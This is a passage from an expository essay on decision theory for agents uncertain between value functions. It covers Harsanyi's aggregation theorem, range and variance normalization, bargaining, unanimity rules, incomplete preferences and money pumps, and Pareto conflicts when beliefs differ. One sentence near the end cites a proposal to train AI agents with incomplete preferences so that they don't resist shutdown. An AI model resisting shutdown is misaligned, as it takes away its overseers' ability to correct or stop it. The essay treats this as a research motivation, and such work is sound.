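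But one of the axioms is completeness, and Riedener acknowledges that much of the comparability between theories comes from it. If Raphael has no idea how the stakes for Martha on one theory compare with the stakes for Baldwin on the other, he has no complete ranking from which to read the answer. Riedener grants that his definition leaves open which comparisons hold and what makes them hold, and he addresses those questions separately. So the theorem explains what a common scale would be but presupposes that there is one. It can still help an agent that is confident about a few comparisons. If the agent is sure that A and C are equally good at equal credences, that fixes the ratio of the two units and every other ranking that depends on it.

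The theorem also applies only to theories that themselves satisfy the axioms. Riedener thinks it is reasonable to have some credence in theories that violate them. He draws the awkward conclusion that the axioms are then false as fully general rules for decisions under uncertainty.

### Do the utilities measure well-being?

When the candidates are people's utility functions, it is also unclear what the agent is adding up. Sen doubted the theorem's link to utilitarianism because its utilities represent preferences among lotteries and need not measure well-being. John Weymark agreed and argued that the linear form has no ethical significance because it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to represent preferences.

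Suppose the two candidates in the running example are people. If we add 4 to all the values and halve the results, person 1 has a utility of 7 for A, 4 for C, 2 for S and 0 for B. Person 2 has the same utilities with A and B exchanged. Now suppose that each person's well-being is the square of their utility, so that person 1's well-being is 49 in A and 16 in C. Both people are then cautious about risks to their own well-being. An agent that weights their utilities equally chooses C, which has a total utility of 8, against 7 for A and B. But total well-being is 49 in A and B and only 32 in C, so a utilitarian would choose A or B. The equal-weights agent satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, but it is adding up the square roots of well-being, which gives priority to people who are badly off.

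In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts the complaint that the theorem supports only a weighted sum, with weights that may be unequal. But she argues that the complaint about well-being has no determinate content, because "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Even where people agreed on which lives went better, their usage didn't settle exactly how much better. She compares this to asking whether one cubic package is "twice as big" as another, which could mean in side length or in volume. In her view, Harsanyi made a helpful stipulation, like a physicist who decides that "mass" will mean rest mass.

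If Greaves is right, the squares in the example have no meaning until someone explains what they measure. She finds few independent scales. If well-being were happiness, and happiness came in discrete steps, we could count the steps between two states. Or happiness might depend on something with a natural scale, such as how often certain neurons fire. She sees no particular reason to expect such scales to track how much a difference matters, whereas a scale based on rankings of lotteries has at least some connection to that. Her conclusion about the word "well-being" is tentative, and she concedes that the critics would be right if the word referred to one of these other scales.

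Fleurbaey and Mongin instead accept Sen's demand for an independent measure and try to meet it with a proof. They imagine an observer who already ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being. Each person's well-being must rank the outcomes as that person's preferences do, but the two scales may otherwise differ. Their crucial assumption is that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries without violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms or Pareto indifference.

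The squares fail this test. By total well-being, A and B are equally good, and both are better than C, which is better than S. An expected-utility observer must therefore rank a coin flip between A and B above every lottery over C and S. But Pareto indifference requires the observer to rank the coin flip equal to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of C and a 25 percent chance of S, so the observer can't extend the ranking to lotteries.

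The general proof uses the same conflict. Harsanyi's theorem makes the observer's utility a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the observer's utility must also rise with total well-being. If we write hᵢ for person i's well-being, these two facts give the equation

f(h1 + … + hn) = b1·f1(h1) + … + bn·fn(hn),

where f and the fᵢ are increasing functions that turn well-being into utility. If well-being varies continuously and people's levels can vary independently, only straight lines solve the equation. Each person's utility is then their well-being, up to the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must also maximize a weighted sum of well-being.

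A defender of the squares can still reject the assumption. People might be too cautious with their own well-being, in which case the observer perhaps shouldn't defer to their unanimous judgments about lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin think the more serious way to resist their result is to doubt the axioms and the Pareto condition. Greaves argues instead that if "well-being" has no meaning independent of lotteries, Fleurbaey and Mongin's extra functions are uninterpreted mathematics. Neither reply determines the weights.

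The same issue arises for moral theories. A theory might recommend the lottery with the highest expected square root of value, which makes sense only if value has a scale that doesn't come from lotteries. Riedener excludes such theories by definition, because he takes each theory's utilities to measure value.

### Weights that stay fixed when the utilities change

Sen also objected that Harsanyi's weights might depend on the utility functions. The theorem starts from one fixed set of functions, so it allows an observer to give Ann twice Bob's weight and then reverse the weights when Ann's tastes change. Mongin answers this with a rule that ranks the options for every possible profile, or combination of utility functions. He adds the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If two profiles assign the same utilities to X and the same utilities to Y, the rule must rank X and Y the same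 way in both.

This, together with Pareto indifference and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, implies that the same weights apply to all profiles, as long as the set of options has at least two dimensions. Other versions of the theorem get equal weights by adding anonymity, which requires that swapping two people's utility functions makes no difference.

In the running example, equal weights select C. Multiplying u1 by 10 gives a new profile, for which the same weights select A. Mongin's rule treats the multiplication as a real increase in what is at stake for candidate 1. If it is only a change of unit, the rule should select the same option before and after. No fixed pair of positive weights can guarantee that, because a large enough multiplier always makes A the best option. Mongin's theorem answers Sen's complaint, but it is useful only to someone who can already compare units across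 candidates.

### Normalizing the candidates

Another approach is to put every candidate on a standard scale before adding. Range normalization sets the value of each candidate's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Both candidates in the running example have a range of 14, so their weights are equal and the agent chooses C. Multiplying u1 by 10 has no effect, because the normalization undoes it.

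Peitler and Schlag derive range normalization from axioms. They consider rules that depend on the candidates' preferences, not on the particular numbers used to represent them, and that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, strong Pareto and anonymity. No such rule satisfies both independence of irrelevant alternatives and menu independence, which requires that removing options never change the ranking of the rest. Peitler and Schlag therefore weaken one of these two axioms at a time.

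Their weaker version of menu independence applies only when every candidate rates each removed option equal to some mixture of the remaining ones. The running example shows how this fixes the weights. A is best for candidate 1 and worst for candidate 2, and B is the reverse. When A and B are the only options, anonymity and the other axioms make the agent indifferent between them. Both candidates rate C and S between A and B, so adding C and S to the menu can't change this. A and B must therefore have equal scores, so 14w1 = 14w2.

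The proof that the agent is indifferent relies on spare alternatives that can replace A and B. With n candidates, the theorem assumes at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives, and Peitler and Schlag show that other rules also satisfy the axioms when there are fewer than 2n + 1 alternatives. If the four outcomes in the example were the only possible ones, the axioms would not single out range normalization.

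Weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives instead leads to a range that covers all possible alternatives, including those not on the menu. Peitler and Schlag motivate this with an example about five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer x to y because x gives them 1,001 toys and y only 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. If we consider only preferences between x and y, x seems better. Once we also consider possible outcomes in which one of the other four dies, an extra toy is clearly a tiny part of that child's range.

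Normalization can reverse recommendations. In another of their examples, a monopolist charges students less than adults. Students then have a consumer surplus (the value they get beyond the price they pay) of $10,000, and adults have $61,250. A uniform price would change these to $2,500 and $80,000. This gives a larger total, but it would reduce students' surplus from 25 percent of their maximum to about 6 percent, while raising adults' from 25 to about 33 percent. If the groups are equally large, range normalization favors charging students less.

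In both versions, options that look irrelevant can affect the weights. Suppose we add an outcome D, worth (−20, 0), which S dominates. Candidate 1's range grows from 14 to 30, its weight falls to less than half of candidate 2's, and the agent switches from C to B. In the version based on the menu, removing options can also change the weights. If only A and C are left, each candidate's range is the difference between its values for A and C, and the agent is indifferent. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu-based version for bargaining and the other for public policy. They warn that a planner who could tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

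Variance normalization gives every candidate the same variance across the options, which requires a further assumption about how much each option counts. If the four outcomes count equally, the weights are again equal and the agent chooses C. If A comes in three nearly identical variants and we count each one separately, the ratio w1/w2 falls from 1 to about 0.95, while the weights under range normalization barely change.

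The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski discusses both methods in the blog post *Comparing Utilities* (2020) and asks whether members of a group could gain by misreporting their preferences. A person gains nothing under either method by multiplying all their utilities by 10. But under range normalization, they can still gain by reporting that an acceptable compromise is nearly worthless to them.

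### Bargaining

Bargaining solutions avoid comparing units by measuring gains from a fallback, the outcome if the parties fail to agree. With S as the fallback, the Nash solution selects C, since the product of the gains is 4 × 4 = 16 and no lottery gives a higher product. Multiplying u1 by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the choice stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same share of the largest gain each could have without leaving the other below the fallback. This gain is 7 for each candidate, from a coin flip between A and C or between B and C. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects C, which gives each candidate 4/7 of its largest gain.

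The fallback now fixes the weights, as the common unit did before. If failure to agree would lead to a coin flip between A and S, worth (5, −2), the Nash solution is a lottery that gives A with probability 11/24 and C otherwise, worth about (6.75, 0.33). This lottery maximizes a weighted sum only if w1/w2 is 4/3, but at that ratio A, C and every lottery between them have the same score, so the weights alone can't identify the solution.

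More generally, Peitler and Schlag prove that no expected-utility ranking reproduces the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution in every bargaining problem. Both solutions sometimes select a coin flip over either of the outcomes it mixes, which violates independence. Peitler and Schlag propose dividing each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get without leaving another party below the fallback, then adding the results. With S as the fallback, this rule also selects C.

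The following table compares the methods on the running example, with S as the fallback for bargaining and all outcomes counting equally for variance:

| Method | Extra assumption | Original example | u1 multiplied by 10 | D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | units are comparable across candidates | C | A | C |
| Range normalization | every candidate gets the same range | C | C | B |
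| Variance normalization | every candidate gets the same variance | C | C | B |
| Nash solution | there is a fallback from which to measure gains | C | C | C |

Bargaining makes most sense for principals who can walk away from an agreement. If an agent is unsure which of two moral theories is true, there are no parties who could walk away, and it isn't clear what the fallback would be. The agent could use the status quo, but it would then have to justify letting the current state of the world affect how much each theory counts.

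## Agents that act only when every candidate agrees

An expected-utility agent that respects unanimity can still go against any one of its candidates. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, it chooses A, although A is 4 units below the status quo according to candidate 2. This doesn't violate any Pareto condition, because every alternative to A is worse according to candidate 1.

A unanimity-only agent is more cautious and leaves the status quo, S, only for an option that dominates it. It therefore accepts C and the coin flip between A and B, but refuses A and B. No non-negative weights rank S above both A and B, because if the weights add up to 1, refusing A requires a w1 of at most 2/7 and refusing B requires a w1 of at least 5/7.

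The agent must therefore give up one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It can give up completeness by leaving S unranked against A and B, or it can keep a complete ranking but violate independence by placing the coin flip above S and S above both A and B.

### Sets of weights

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann asked whether rationality requires a definite preference between all lotteries. An agent that doesn't know how its candidates' units compare has a specific reason to doubt completeness, because any single pair of weights would imply an exact comparison between those units.

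Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that the expected-utility axioms other than completeness still give an expected-utility representation, but with a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as great as Y's under every function in the set. If X has the higher expected utility under some functions and Y under others, the agent leaves them unranked.

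Unanimity adds the requirement that each function in the agent's set be a weighted sum of the candidates. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) shows that if the candidates have complete rankings and the agent satisfies semistrong Pareto, a convex set of non-negative weight vectors represents the agent's ranking. A weight vector is a list of weights, such as (0.6, 0.4), and a convex set contains every average of the vectors in it. The agent ranks one option above another if no vector in the set gives the first option a lower score and at least one gives it a higher score.

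The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is:

| Range of w1 | Score of A | A compared with S | A compared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 only | 4.4 | better | better |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.6 to 4.4 | better | unranked |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −1.2 to 7.2 | unranked | unranked |
| 0 to 1 | −4 to 10 | unranked | unranked |

An agent with a single vector is Harsanyi's agent. The full range from 0 to 1 gives pure Pareto dominance because it includes the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which represent each candidate on its own. Ranges in between allow some losses. An agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 accepts a loss for one candidate if the other gains more than 1.5 times as much. It ranks A above S because A gains 10 units for candidate 1 and loses 4 for candidate 2, a ratio of 2.5. With the range from 0.2 to 0.8, the ratio has to exceed 4, so the agent refuses A. It still accepts a lottery with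 a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C, which is worth (7.6, −0.8). An agent with the full range refuses both A and the lottery.

The intermediate ranges still depend on the choice of units. If we multiply u1 by 10 and keep the range from 0.4 to 0.6, the agent treats candidate 1 as ten times as important as before. Rescaling a candidate doesn't affect the full range, so an agent that knows nothing about how the units compare can still use it. An agent with partial knowledge, for example that a unit of u1 is worth between half a unit and two units of u2, can use a narrower range and will act more often.

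An incomplete ranking, however, doesn't settle whether the agent should stay at S, because it ranks neither S nor A as better. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, the economist Truman Bewley added a rule he called inertia, under which an agent accepts an alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. Bewley's agent was uncertain about probabilities, but the rule works equally well for values. A unanimity-only agent is one that has the full range of weights and follows inertia.

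### Candidates that are undecided themselves

A moral theory's ranking may be incomplete because the theory says that lives and liberty both matter but gives no exact rate of exchange between them. Danan and colleagues note that incompleteness can also arise when observers can identify only part of a person's complete ranking. Their theorem covers both cases by giving each candidate its own convex set of utility functions. Semistrong Pareto then implies that every function in the agent's set is a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, of one function from each candidate's set, plus a constant. This requires a technical condition, which holds if each candidate's set comes from finitely many functions or if the candidates agree sufficiently about some pair of lotteries. Without the condition, some of the agent's functions may only be limits of such sums.

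Pareto indifference alone leads to a formula in which the agent may add one of a candidate's functions and subtract another. In an example by Danan and colleagues, candidate 1 has a single utility function and candidate 2 has a range of them. The two candidates are never both indifferent between two different lotteries, so Pareto indifference never applies and the agent may rank the lotteries in any way that satisfies the other axioms.

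The agent's weights are also harder to identify, because the same utility function can result from different readings of the candidates as well as from different weights. We also can't always describe the agent by one set of weights and one set of readings of each candidate. For example, it may give candidate 1 three quarters of the weight under one reading of candidate 2, and only one quarter under another.

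The theorem allows an agent to be much more decisive than its candidates. Suppose candidate 1 ranks A above S, but candidate 2 is unsure about A. Candidate 2's utility functions give A every value from −4 to 8, so it leaves A and S unranked. If the agent selects the function that gives A the value −4 and weights candidates 1 and 2 by 0.2 and 0.8, A scores −1.2 and the agent ranks S above A, although neither candidate does. Semistrong Pareto permits this because the candidates don't both rate A at least as high as S.

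Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a condition that rules it out. If no candidate rates X at least as high as Y, the agent must not do so either. In the example, no candidate rates S at least as high as A, so the agent may rank A above S or leave them unranked, but it may not rank S above A or call them equal.

Kurata and Nakamura call this condition the dual of the Pareto principle. Semistrong Pareto requires every function in the agent's set to come from some combination of the candidates' functions, while the dual requires the agent's set to contain, for every combination, a weighted sum with non-negative weights that are not all zero. This result assumes that all the functions agree strictly on at least one pair of outcomes, as they do on C and S. The proof is another separation argument. If the agent's set contained no weighted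 sum of some combination, the boundary between the set and all such sums would give two lotteries that the agent ranks one way, although each candidate has a function that strictly ranks them the other way.

If all the candidates share a utility function, the dual condition requires the agent to keep it. If they all have the same set of utility functions, the two conditions together require the agent to have that set too. So when all of an agent's moral theories leave a question open to the same degree, the agent must be equally undecided.

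This restriction on false precision is useful for a cautious agent, but it doesn't guarantee that every candidate has influence, because the weights can differ between combinations and some can be zero. In the example, an agent that adopts u1 and ignores candidate 2 satisfies both conditions. If every candidate has a complete ranking, there is only one combination, and the dual adds nothing to semistrong Pareto.

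### Better than the status quo, though neither outcome is

The unanimity-only agent prefers the coin flip between A and B to S, although it prefers neither A nor B to S. Lederman finds such preferences suspicious. In his example, a consumer can gain four apples for two oranges or gain four oranges for two apples, and has no preference between keeping what they have and making either trade. A coin flip between the trades gains one apple and one orange on average, but the consumer will end up making one of the trades, and prefers neither to their current holdings. Lederman proposes the axiom of Negative Dominance, which requires that an agent who prefers one lottery to another also prefer at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second.

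Lederman shows that the preference for the coin flip follows from a much weaker assumption than averaging apples and oranges separately. Separate averages lose the information about how the fruits are combined. For instance, a coin flip between gaining four of each and losing two of each has the same averages as the original one. The weaker assumption is that the consumer values lotteries at their average when only one kind of fruit is at stake. Gaining or losing four apples with equal chances is then as good as no change, and so is gaining or losing four oranges. By independence, an equal chance of each of the four results is also as good as no change.

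We now add four oranges to the result in which the consumer loses four apples, and four apples to the result in which they lose four oranges. The new lottery is better than no change. The consumer gains four oranges in two of its four results, and either loses no apples or loses four. Together, these two results are as good as gaining four oranges for two apples, and the other two are as good as gaining four apples for two oranges. So the coin flip between these two trades is better than no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

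Lederman responds by giving up independence while keeping an incomplete ranking. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance instead. They describe a choice between a job offer with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, and a coin flip between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin flip gives $150,000 and 30 days on average, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably choose the fixed package. Yet they may not prefer it to either of the packages the coin flip could give them. Francis and Gustafsson argue that the choice should depend on how good the outcomes are in each respect, and that Negative Dominance puts too much emphasis on their overall ranking.

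Their reply is even stronger when the respects are candidate value functions. The coin flip between A and B is worth 3 more than S whether candidate 1 or candidate 2 is right. An agent that refuses the coin flip because it can't rank the outcomes therefore takes the worse option whichever candidate is right. Negative Dominance is more attractive in the consumer's case, because there is no fact about whether only the apples or only the oranges matter.

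### Ranking by the lowest candidate value

An agent can keep a complete ranking if it gives up independence and scores each option by its lowest expected value across the candidates, as in the earlier example about equality. This agent refuses A and B and accepts the coin flip and C, as the unanimity-only agent does. It never ranks an option above one that every candidate strictly prefers, because if all of the preferred option's expected values are higher, so is its lowest.

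Its behavior differs once it has left S. Consider a lottery worth (3, 4.75) that gives C with probability 7/8 and B otherwise. The agent ranks C above this lottery because C's lowest value is 4 and the lottery's is 3, even though C is worth 0.75 less under candidate 2. It also ranks the lottery equal to the coin flip, worth (3, 3), although the lottery is better under candidate 2 and no worse under candidate 1. The agent therefore considers only the lowest value that any candidate assigns to an option, and it violates strong Pareto unless it has a rule for breaking ties.

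The rule also requires more comparability between candidates than a weighted sum does, because finding the lowest value means comparing the candidates' levels, which depend on their zero points as well as their units. Setting both zeros at the status quo makes the rule compare gains, but the units still matter. If we multiply u1 by 10, an agent with equal weights switches from C to A, as the previous section showed. The agent that looks at the lowest value moves the other way, to a lottery that gives B with a probability of about 42 percent and C otherwise, because candidate 1's gains are now numerically so large that candidate 2 usually has the lowest value.

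A less extreme version uses the earlier ranges of weights and scores each option by its lowest weighted sum in the range. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, A and B each score 1.6, the coin flip scores 3 and C scores 4. The agent now ranks A and B above S, but it still violates independence, because it ranks the coin flip above both of its outcomes.

### Inaction and the starting point

The most obvious drawback of requiring unanimity is that the agent often does nothing. It would refuse A even if A raised value by 10,000 units under candidate 1 and lowered it by 0.01 under candidate 2. Adding a candidate that assigns C a slightly lower value than S would make the agent refuse C as well. If two candidates are exactly opposed, the agent can make only changes that leave value the same under both.

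Some of this inaction comes from judging each choice separately. Suppose an agent gets two independent opportunities, one with the values of A and one with the values of B, and the values are additive. Together they are worth (6, 6), so every candidate ranks accepting both above refusing both. An agent that considers them one at a time refuses both, but an agent that applies the unanimity test to whole policies accepts them as a package. This works only if the agent can foresee the second opportunity or reasonably estimate its probability.

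The agent's choices also depend on where it starts. From S, it moves to C. If it starts at A, it stays there, because no option dominates A. So if an accident moves the world from S to A, the agent will not reverse the change, although it would have refused to make the change itself. The agent could treat S as a permanent reference point and always return to it. But returning from A would lower the value by 10 units according to candidate 1, and the unanimity requirement was supposed to prevent such losses.

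Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, regards this dependence on the starting point as normal. In his example, one committee member wants pepperoni on the pizza, another wants mushrooms, and any change requires unanimous agreement, so the committee keeps whichever topping it has. He compares this to a financial market, where traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market as a whole has no preference between two distributions of it. He also shows that such a committee can represent any acyclic ranking of finitely many outcomes. Such a ranking, if incomplete, can therefore be interpreted as unanimity among a set of candidates, even if the agent has no separate parts.

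For an agent that serves several principals, keeping the status quo unless all of them agree to a change may be a reasonable way to respect what each already has. This default is harder to justify for an agent that is uncertain about morality, since the status quo has no special authority under most of the theories it is considering.

### Sequences of choices that end worse

Incomplete rankings also seem to expose agents to bad sequences of trades. Suppose a small fee lowers an option's value by 0.1 under each candidate, so that A with the fee is worth (9.9, −4.1). An agent that freely swaps unranked options might trade A for C, and then C for A with the fee. Both trades are permissible, but the agent ends up with an option that is worse than A under both candidates.

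An agent that acts only when every candidate agrees keeps what it has unless a trade raises expected value under at least one candidate value function and lowers it under none. No sequence of such trades can leave it with a certain loss.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson constructs a more elaborate sequence meant to show that rationality requires completeness. In the running example, the agent starts with A and gets up to four offers: A with one fee, A with two fees, C, and C with one fee. Accepting an offer ends the sequence, and an agent who refuses all four keeps A without paying a fee.

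The agent reasons backward. At the last offer, A and C with the fee are unranked, so it might end up with either. At the third offer, accepting gives C, while refusing might give C with the fee, which is worse, and can't give anything better than C, so the agent would accept as a precaution. At the second offer, it would therefore be choosing between A with two fees and C, which are unranked, so either might happen. Refusing the first offer might then lead to A with two fees and can't lead to anything better than A with one fee. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays for something it could have kept for free.

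An agent that follows inertia avoids the trap. It knows that it would refuse the last offer and keep A, and that it would do the same with the earlier offers. But inertia conflicts with one of Gustafsson's assumptions, decision-tree separability, which says that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. Under inertia, the choice between the same two options can also depend on which one the agent already has.

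Gustafsson's argument needs this and several other assumptions, and Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that arguments of this kind need more assumptions to work against incomplete preferences than against cyclic ones. The post *There are no coherence theorems* says that a crucial assumption of these arguments is probably false. It also stresses that their conclusions, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, are not theorems.

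An agent can also avoid such losses without giving special treatment to the status quo. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes that the agent look ahead and choose any plan that isn't dominated by an acceptable plan that was available earlier. An agent that has exchanged A for C would then refuse to pay the fee to exchange C for A, because it could have kept A without paying. Petersen proves that agents who follow this rule never accept a certain loss and never pass up a certain gain. The proofs also cover choices under uncertainty, with some differences depending on how the agent plans.

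Passing up gains is the more serious problem for a unanimity-only agent. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retract Wentworth's earlier claim that the committee does nothing wrong. They imagine two people, David and John, who share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities for three of the toppings are as follows:

| Topping | David | John |
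|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With the vetoes, David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If they agree in advance to give up both vetoes, David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2.

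If the second situation is three times as likely as the first, giving up both vetoes lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the two randomize which vetoes they give up when they sign their agreement. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 1/3, the overall chance of anchovy stays the same, and a 25 percent chance of mushroom becomes a 25 percent chance of pepperoni. David's expected utility rises to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that an agent whose strategy isn't dominated must maximize a utility function.

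Their argument assumes that David and John have the same beliefs about which offers will come. They also admit that the pair think ahead when signing the agreement but not when trading. Petersen argues that incomplete preferences don't lead to dominated strategies, because an agent can plan ahead without completing its ranking. The dispute matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they remain useful but don't resist being shut down.

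Stiennon's theorem narrows the disagreement. If the available policies form a convex set, any undominated policy maximizes some weighted sum of the candidates, so Wentworth and Lorell are right that an agent that plans well will behave as if it had weights. But the agent may find many undominated policies acceptable at the start, and choosing one doesn't mean it ranked that policy above the others. Petersen compares this to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have gone to the water.

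A unanimity-only agent can therefore avoid missing gains by choosing an undominated policy that also dominates doing nothing. In the running example, C is such a policy. The weights that fit the agent's choice depend on the options it expects to have.

Ranking by the lowest value creates a different problem over time. Suppose the agent can pay the small fee for a coin flip between A and B. The gamble is worth (2.9, 2.9), so the agent prefers it to S. If the coin selects A, the agent has (9.9, −4.1), which scores −4.1, so it pays a second fee to return to S and ends with (−0.2, −0.2). The same happens if the coin selects B. An agent that foresees this won't pay for the coin flip, and so gives up an expected gain of 2.9 under each candidate. It could keep the gain by committing in advance not to return to S, but it would want to break the commitment once the coin had landed.

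### Small weights and missing candidates

The difference between weighting the candidates and requiring unanimity grows as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose the agent learns to scale up A, reaching outcomes worth (10t, −4t) for larger and larger t. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, such an outcome scores 4.4t, so the agent chooses the largest t it can reach. If candidate 2 is right and t is 100, the result is 400 units worse than the status quo. With less weight on candidate 2, the agent accepts even worse trades. If the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, it accepts any loss to candidate 2 smaller than 19 times candidate 1's gain.

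A range of weights can restrict the ratio of losses to gains without limiting the size of the losses. An agent with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 prefers (10t, −4t) to S for every t. With the range from 0.2 to 0.8, it leaves these outcomes unranked against S but still prefers (20t, −4t) for every t. Only the full range excludes every trade that lowers expected value under at least one candidate. An agent that requires unanimity gives a candidate with a credence of 1 percent the same veto as one with a credence of 90 percent.

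Even this protection holds only in expectation. The agent would accept a coin flip between (1,000, −400) and (−400, 1,000) because its expected value is 300 under each candidate. Once the coin has landed, the outcome is 400 units below the status quo under one candidate, but the agent has no unanimous reason to go back because doing so would be worse under the other. If the utility functions are accurate, they already account for that risk. If one of them understates how bad the −400 outcome is, the agent may have accepted a gamble that is worse than the status quo under the corrected function.

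Requiring unanimity gives no protection to a value function that is missing from the set. Suppose the right value function gives C a value of −50, because C uses up something that neither candidate values. Both candidates still rate C above S, so strong Pareto requires the agent to rank C above S. If a more capable agent finds an option that each candidate values at 4.1 but the right value function values at −500, it will prefer that option to C. Adding candidates makes the set more likely to include the right one, but every candidate has a veto, so a single candidate that rates every change as harmful would stop the agent from acting.

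## Why no agent can respect unanimity when beliefs differ

So far, all the candidates have shared the same probabilities and differed only in the values they assign to outcomes. But many real disagreements are about facts. As Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) note in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, everyone wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to achieve them.

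Harsanyi's assumptions conflict when the parties differ in both beliefs and values. Outside some special cases, an expected-utility agent can satisfy weak Pareto only by copying the beliefs and values of a single party, and it can't satisfy strong Pareto.

### Acts, states and beliefs

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of such choices, subjective expected utility, in 1954. It uses acts instead of lotteries. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to one outcome in the states where it rains and another in the rest. An event is a set of states, such as those where it rains.

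Savage proved that if a person's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, the person ranks acts by expected utility, using their own probabilities for the states. The ranking determines these probabilities exactly, and the utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. This works only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. Otherwise, someone who bets heavily on rain may think rain likely, or may have more use for money when it rains.

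In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann simplified the theory by letting acts yield lotteries with agreed probabilities, like a horse race in which the prizes are spins of a roulette wheel. The examples below use their version.

Some candidate value functions come without beliefs. A moral theory may imply that an animal's pain matters as much as a human's without implying anything about which farming laws would reduce animals' pain. A reward function that only scores outcomes also comes without beliefs. The agent can evaluate all such candidates with its own probabilities, so Harsanyi's theorem applies as before.

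A candidate that ranks acts reflects beliefs as well as values. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin describes an insurer considering a new kind of policy. The insurer doesn't know how to elicit experts' probabilities, so he asks them to rank the possible versions of the policy. Each ranking depends on both what the expert expects to happen and how much the expert thinks it matters. A person's overall view of what an agent should do also combines beliefs and values.

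A value model that an agent learns together with a world model can also contain beliefs. A driver who avoids the highway may dislike highways or may expect a traffic jam. If the agent learns to rank routes as the driver does, it may be copying a belief about traffic. From here on, "party" means a candidate with its own probabilities and utilities.

### Two acts that both parties rank the same way

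Suppose party 1 gives event E a probability of 0.8 and wants outcome c. Party 2 gives E a probability of 0.2 and wants a different outcome, c′. Each party assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome it wants and 0 to the other. Act a yields c if E occurs and c′ otherwise, and act b does the reverse.

| Act | If E occurs | If E doesn't occur | Value to party 1 | Value to party 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | c′ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
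| b | c′ | c | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both parties prefer a, 0.8 to 0.2, because each expects a to produce the outcome it wants. The construction comes from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997).

Now consider an agent that gives E a probability of p and weights the parties' utilities by w1 and w2. It values c at w1 and c′ at w2. Act a is therefore worth pw1 + (1 − p)w2, and act b is worth pw2 + (1 − p)w1. The advantage of a over b is

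(2p − 1)(w1 − w2).

This is positive only if the two factors have the same sign, so the agent must either think E more likely than not and give party 1 more weight, or think E less likely than not and give party 2 more weight. If it sides with party 1 about E and with party 2 about the outcomes, it prefers b. If it thinks E is exactly as likely as not, or weights the parties equally, it is indifferent, which also violates weak Pareto.

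Averaging people's beliefs and utilities can even reverse a unanimous preference. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* adapts an example that Howard Raiffa published in 1968. Alice thinks the first of two states has a probability of 0.2, and Bob thinks 0.7. Option x gives Alice a utility of 10 in the first state and 3 in the second, and gives Bob 2 and 9. Option y gives Alice 1 and 6, and gives Bob 9 and 2. Both prefer y, Alice by an expected utility of 5.0 to 4.4 and Bob by 6.9 to 4.1. But if we average their probabilities and their utilities, x has an expected utility of 6 and y only 4.45.

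The parties don't have to disagree as sharply as in the first example. Suppose they give E probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Consider the event that E occurs and a spinner with an agreed 60 percent chance of red lands on red. Party 1 gives this event a probability of 0.54 and party 2 gives it 0.48, so we can define the two acts using this event instead of E. In Savage's theory we don't need a spinner, because the axioms let us divide events as finely as we like. Mongin shows that any difference in probabilities then produces infinitely many cases like a and b, provided the parties rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

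### From two acts to dictatorship

The two acts alone don't force the agent to adopt either party's views completely. With p = 0.55 and weights 0.6 and 0.4, the agent leans only slightly towards party 1 on both questions and still prefers a to b by 0.02.

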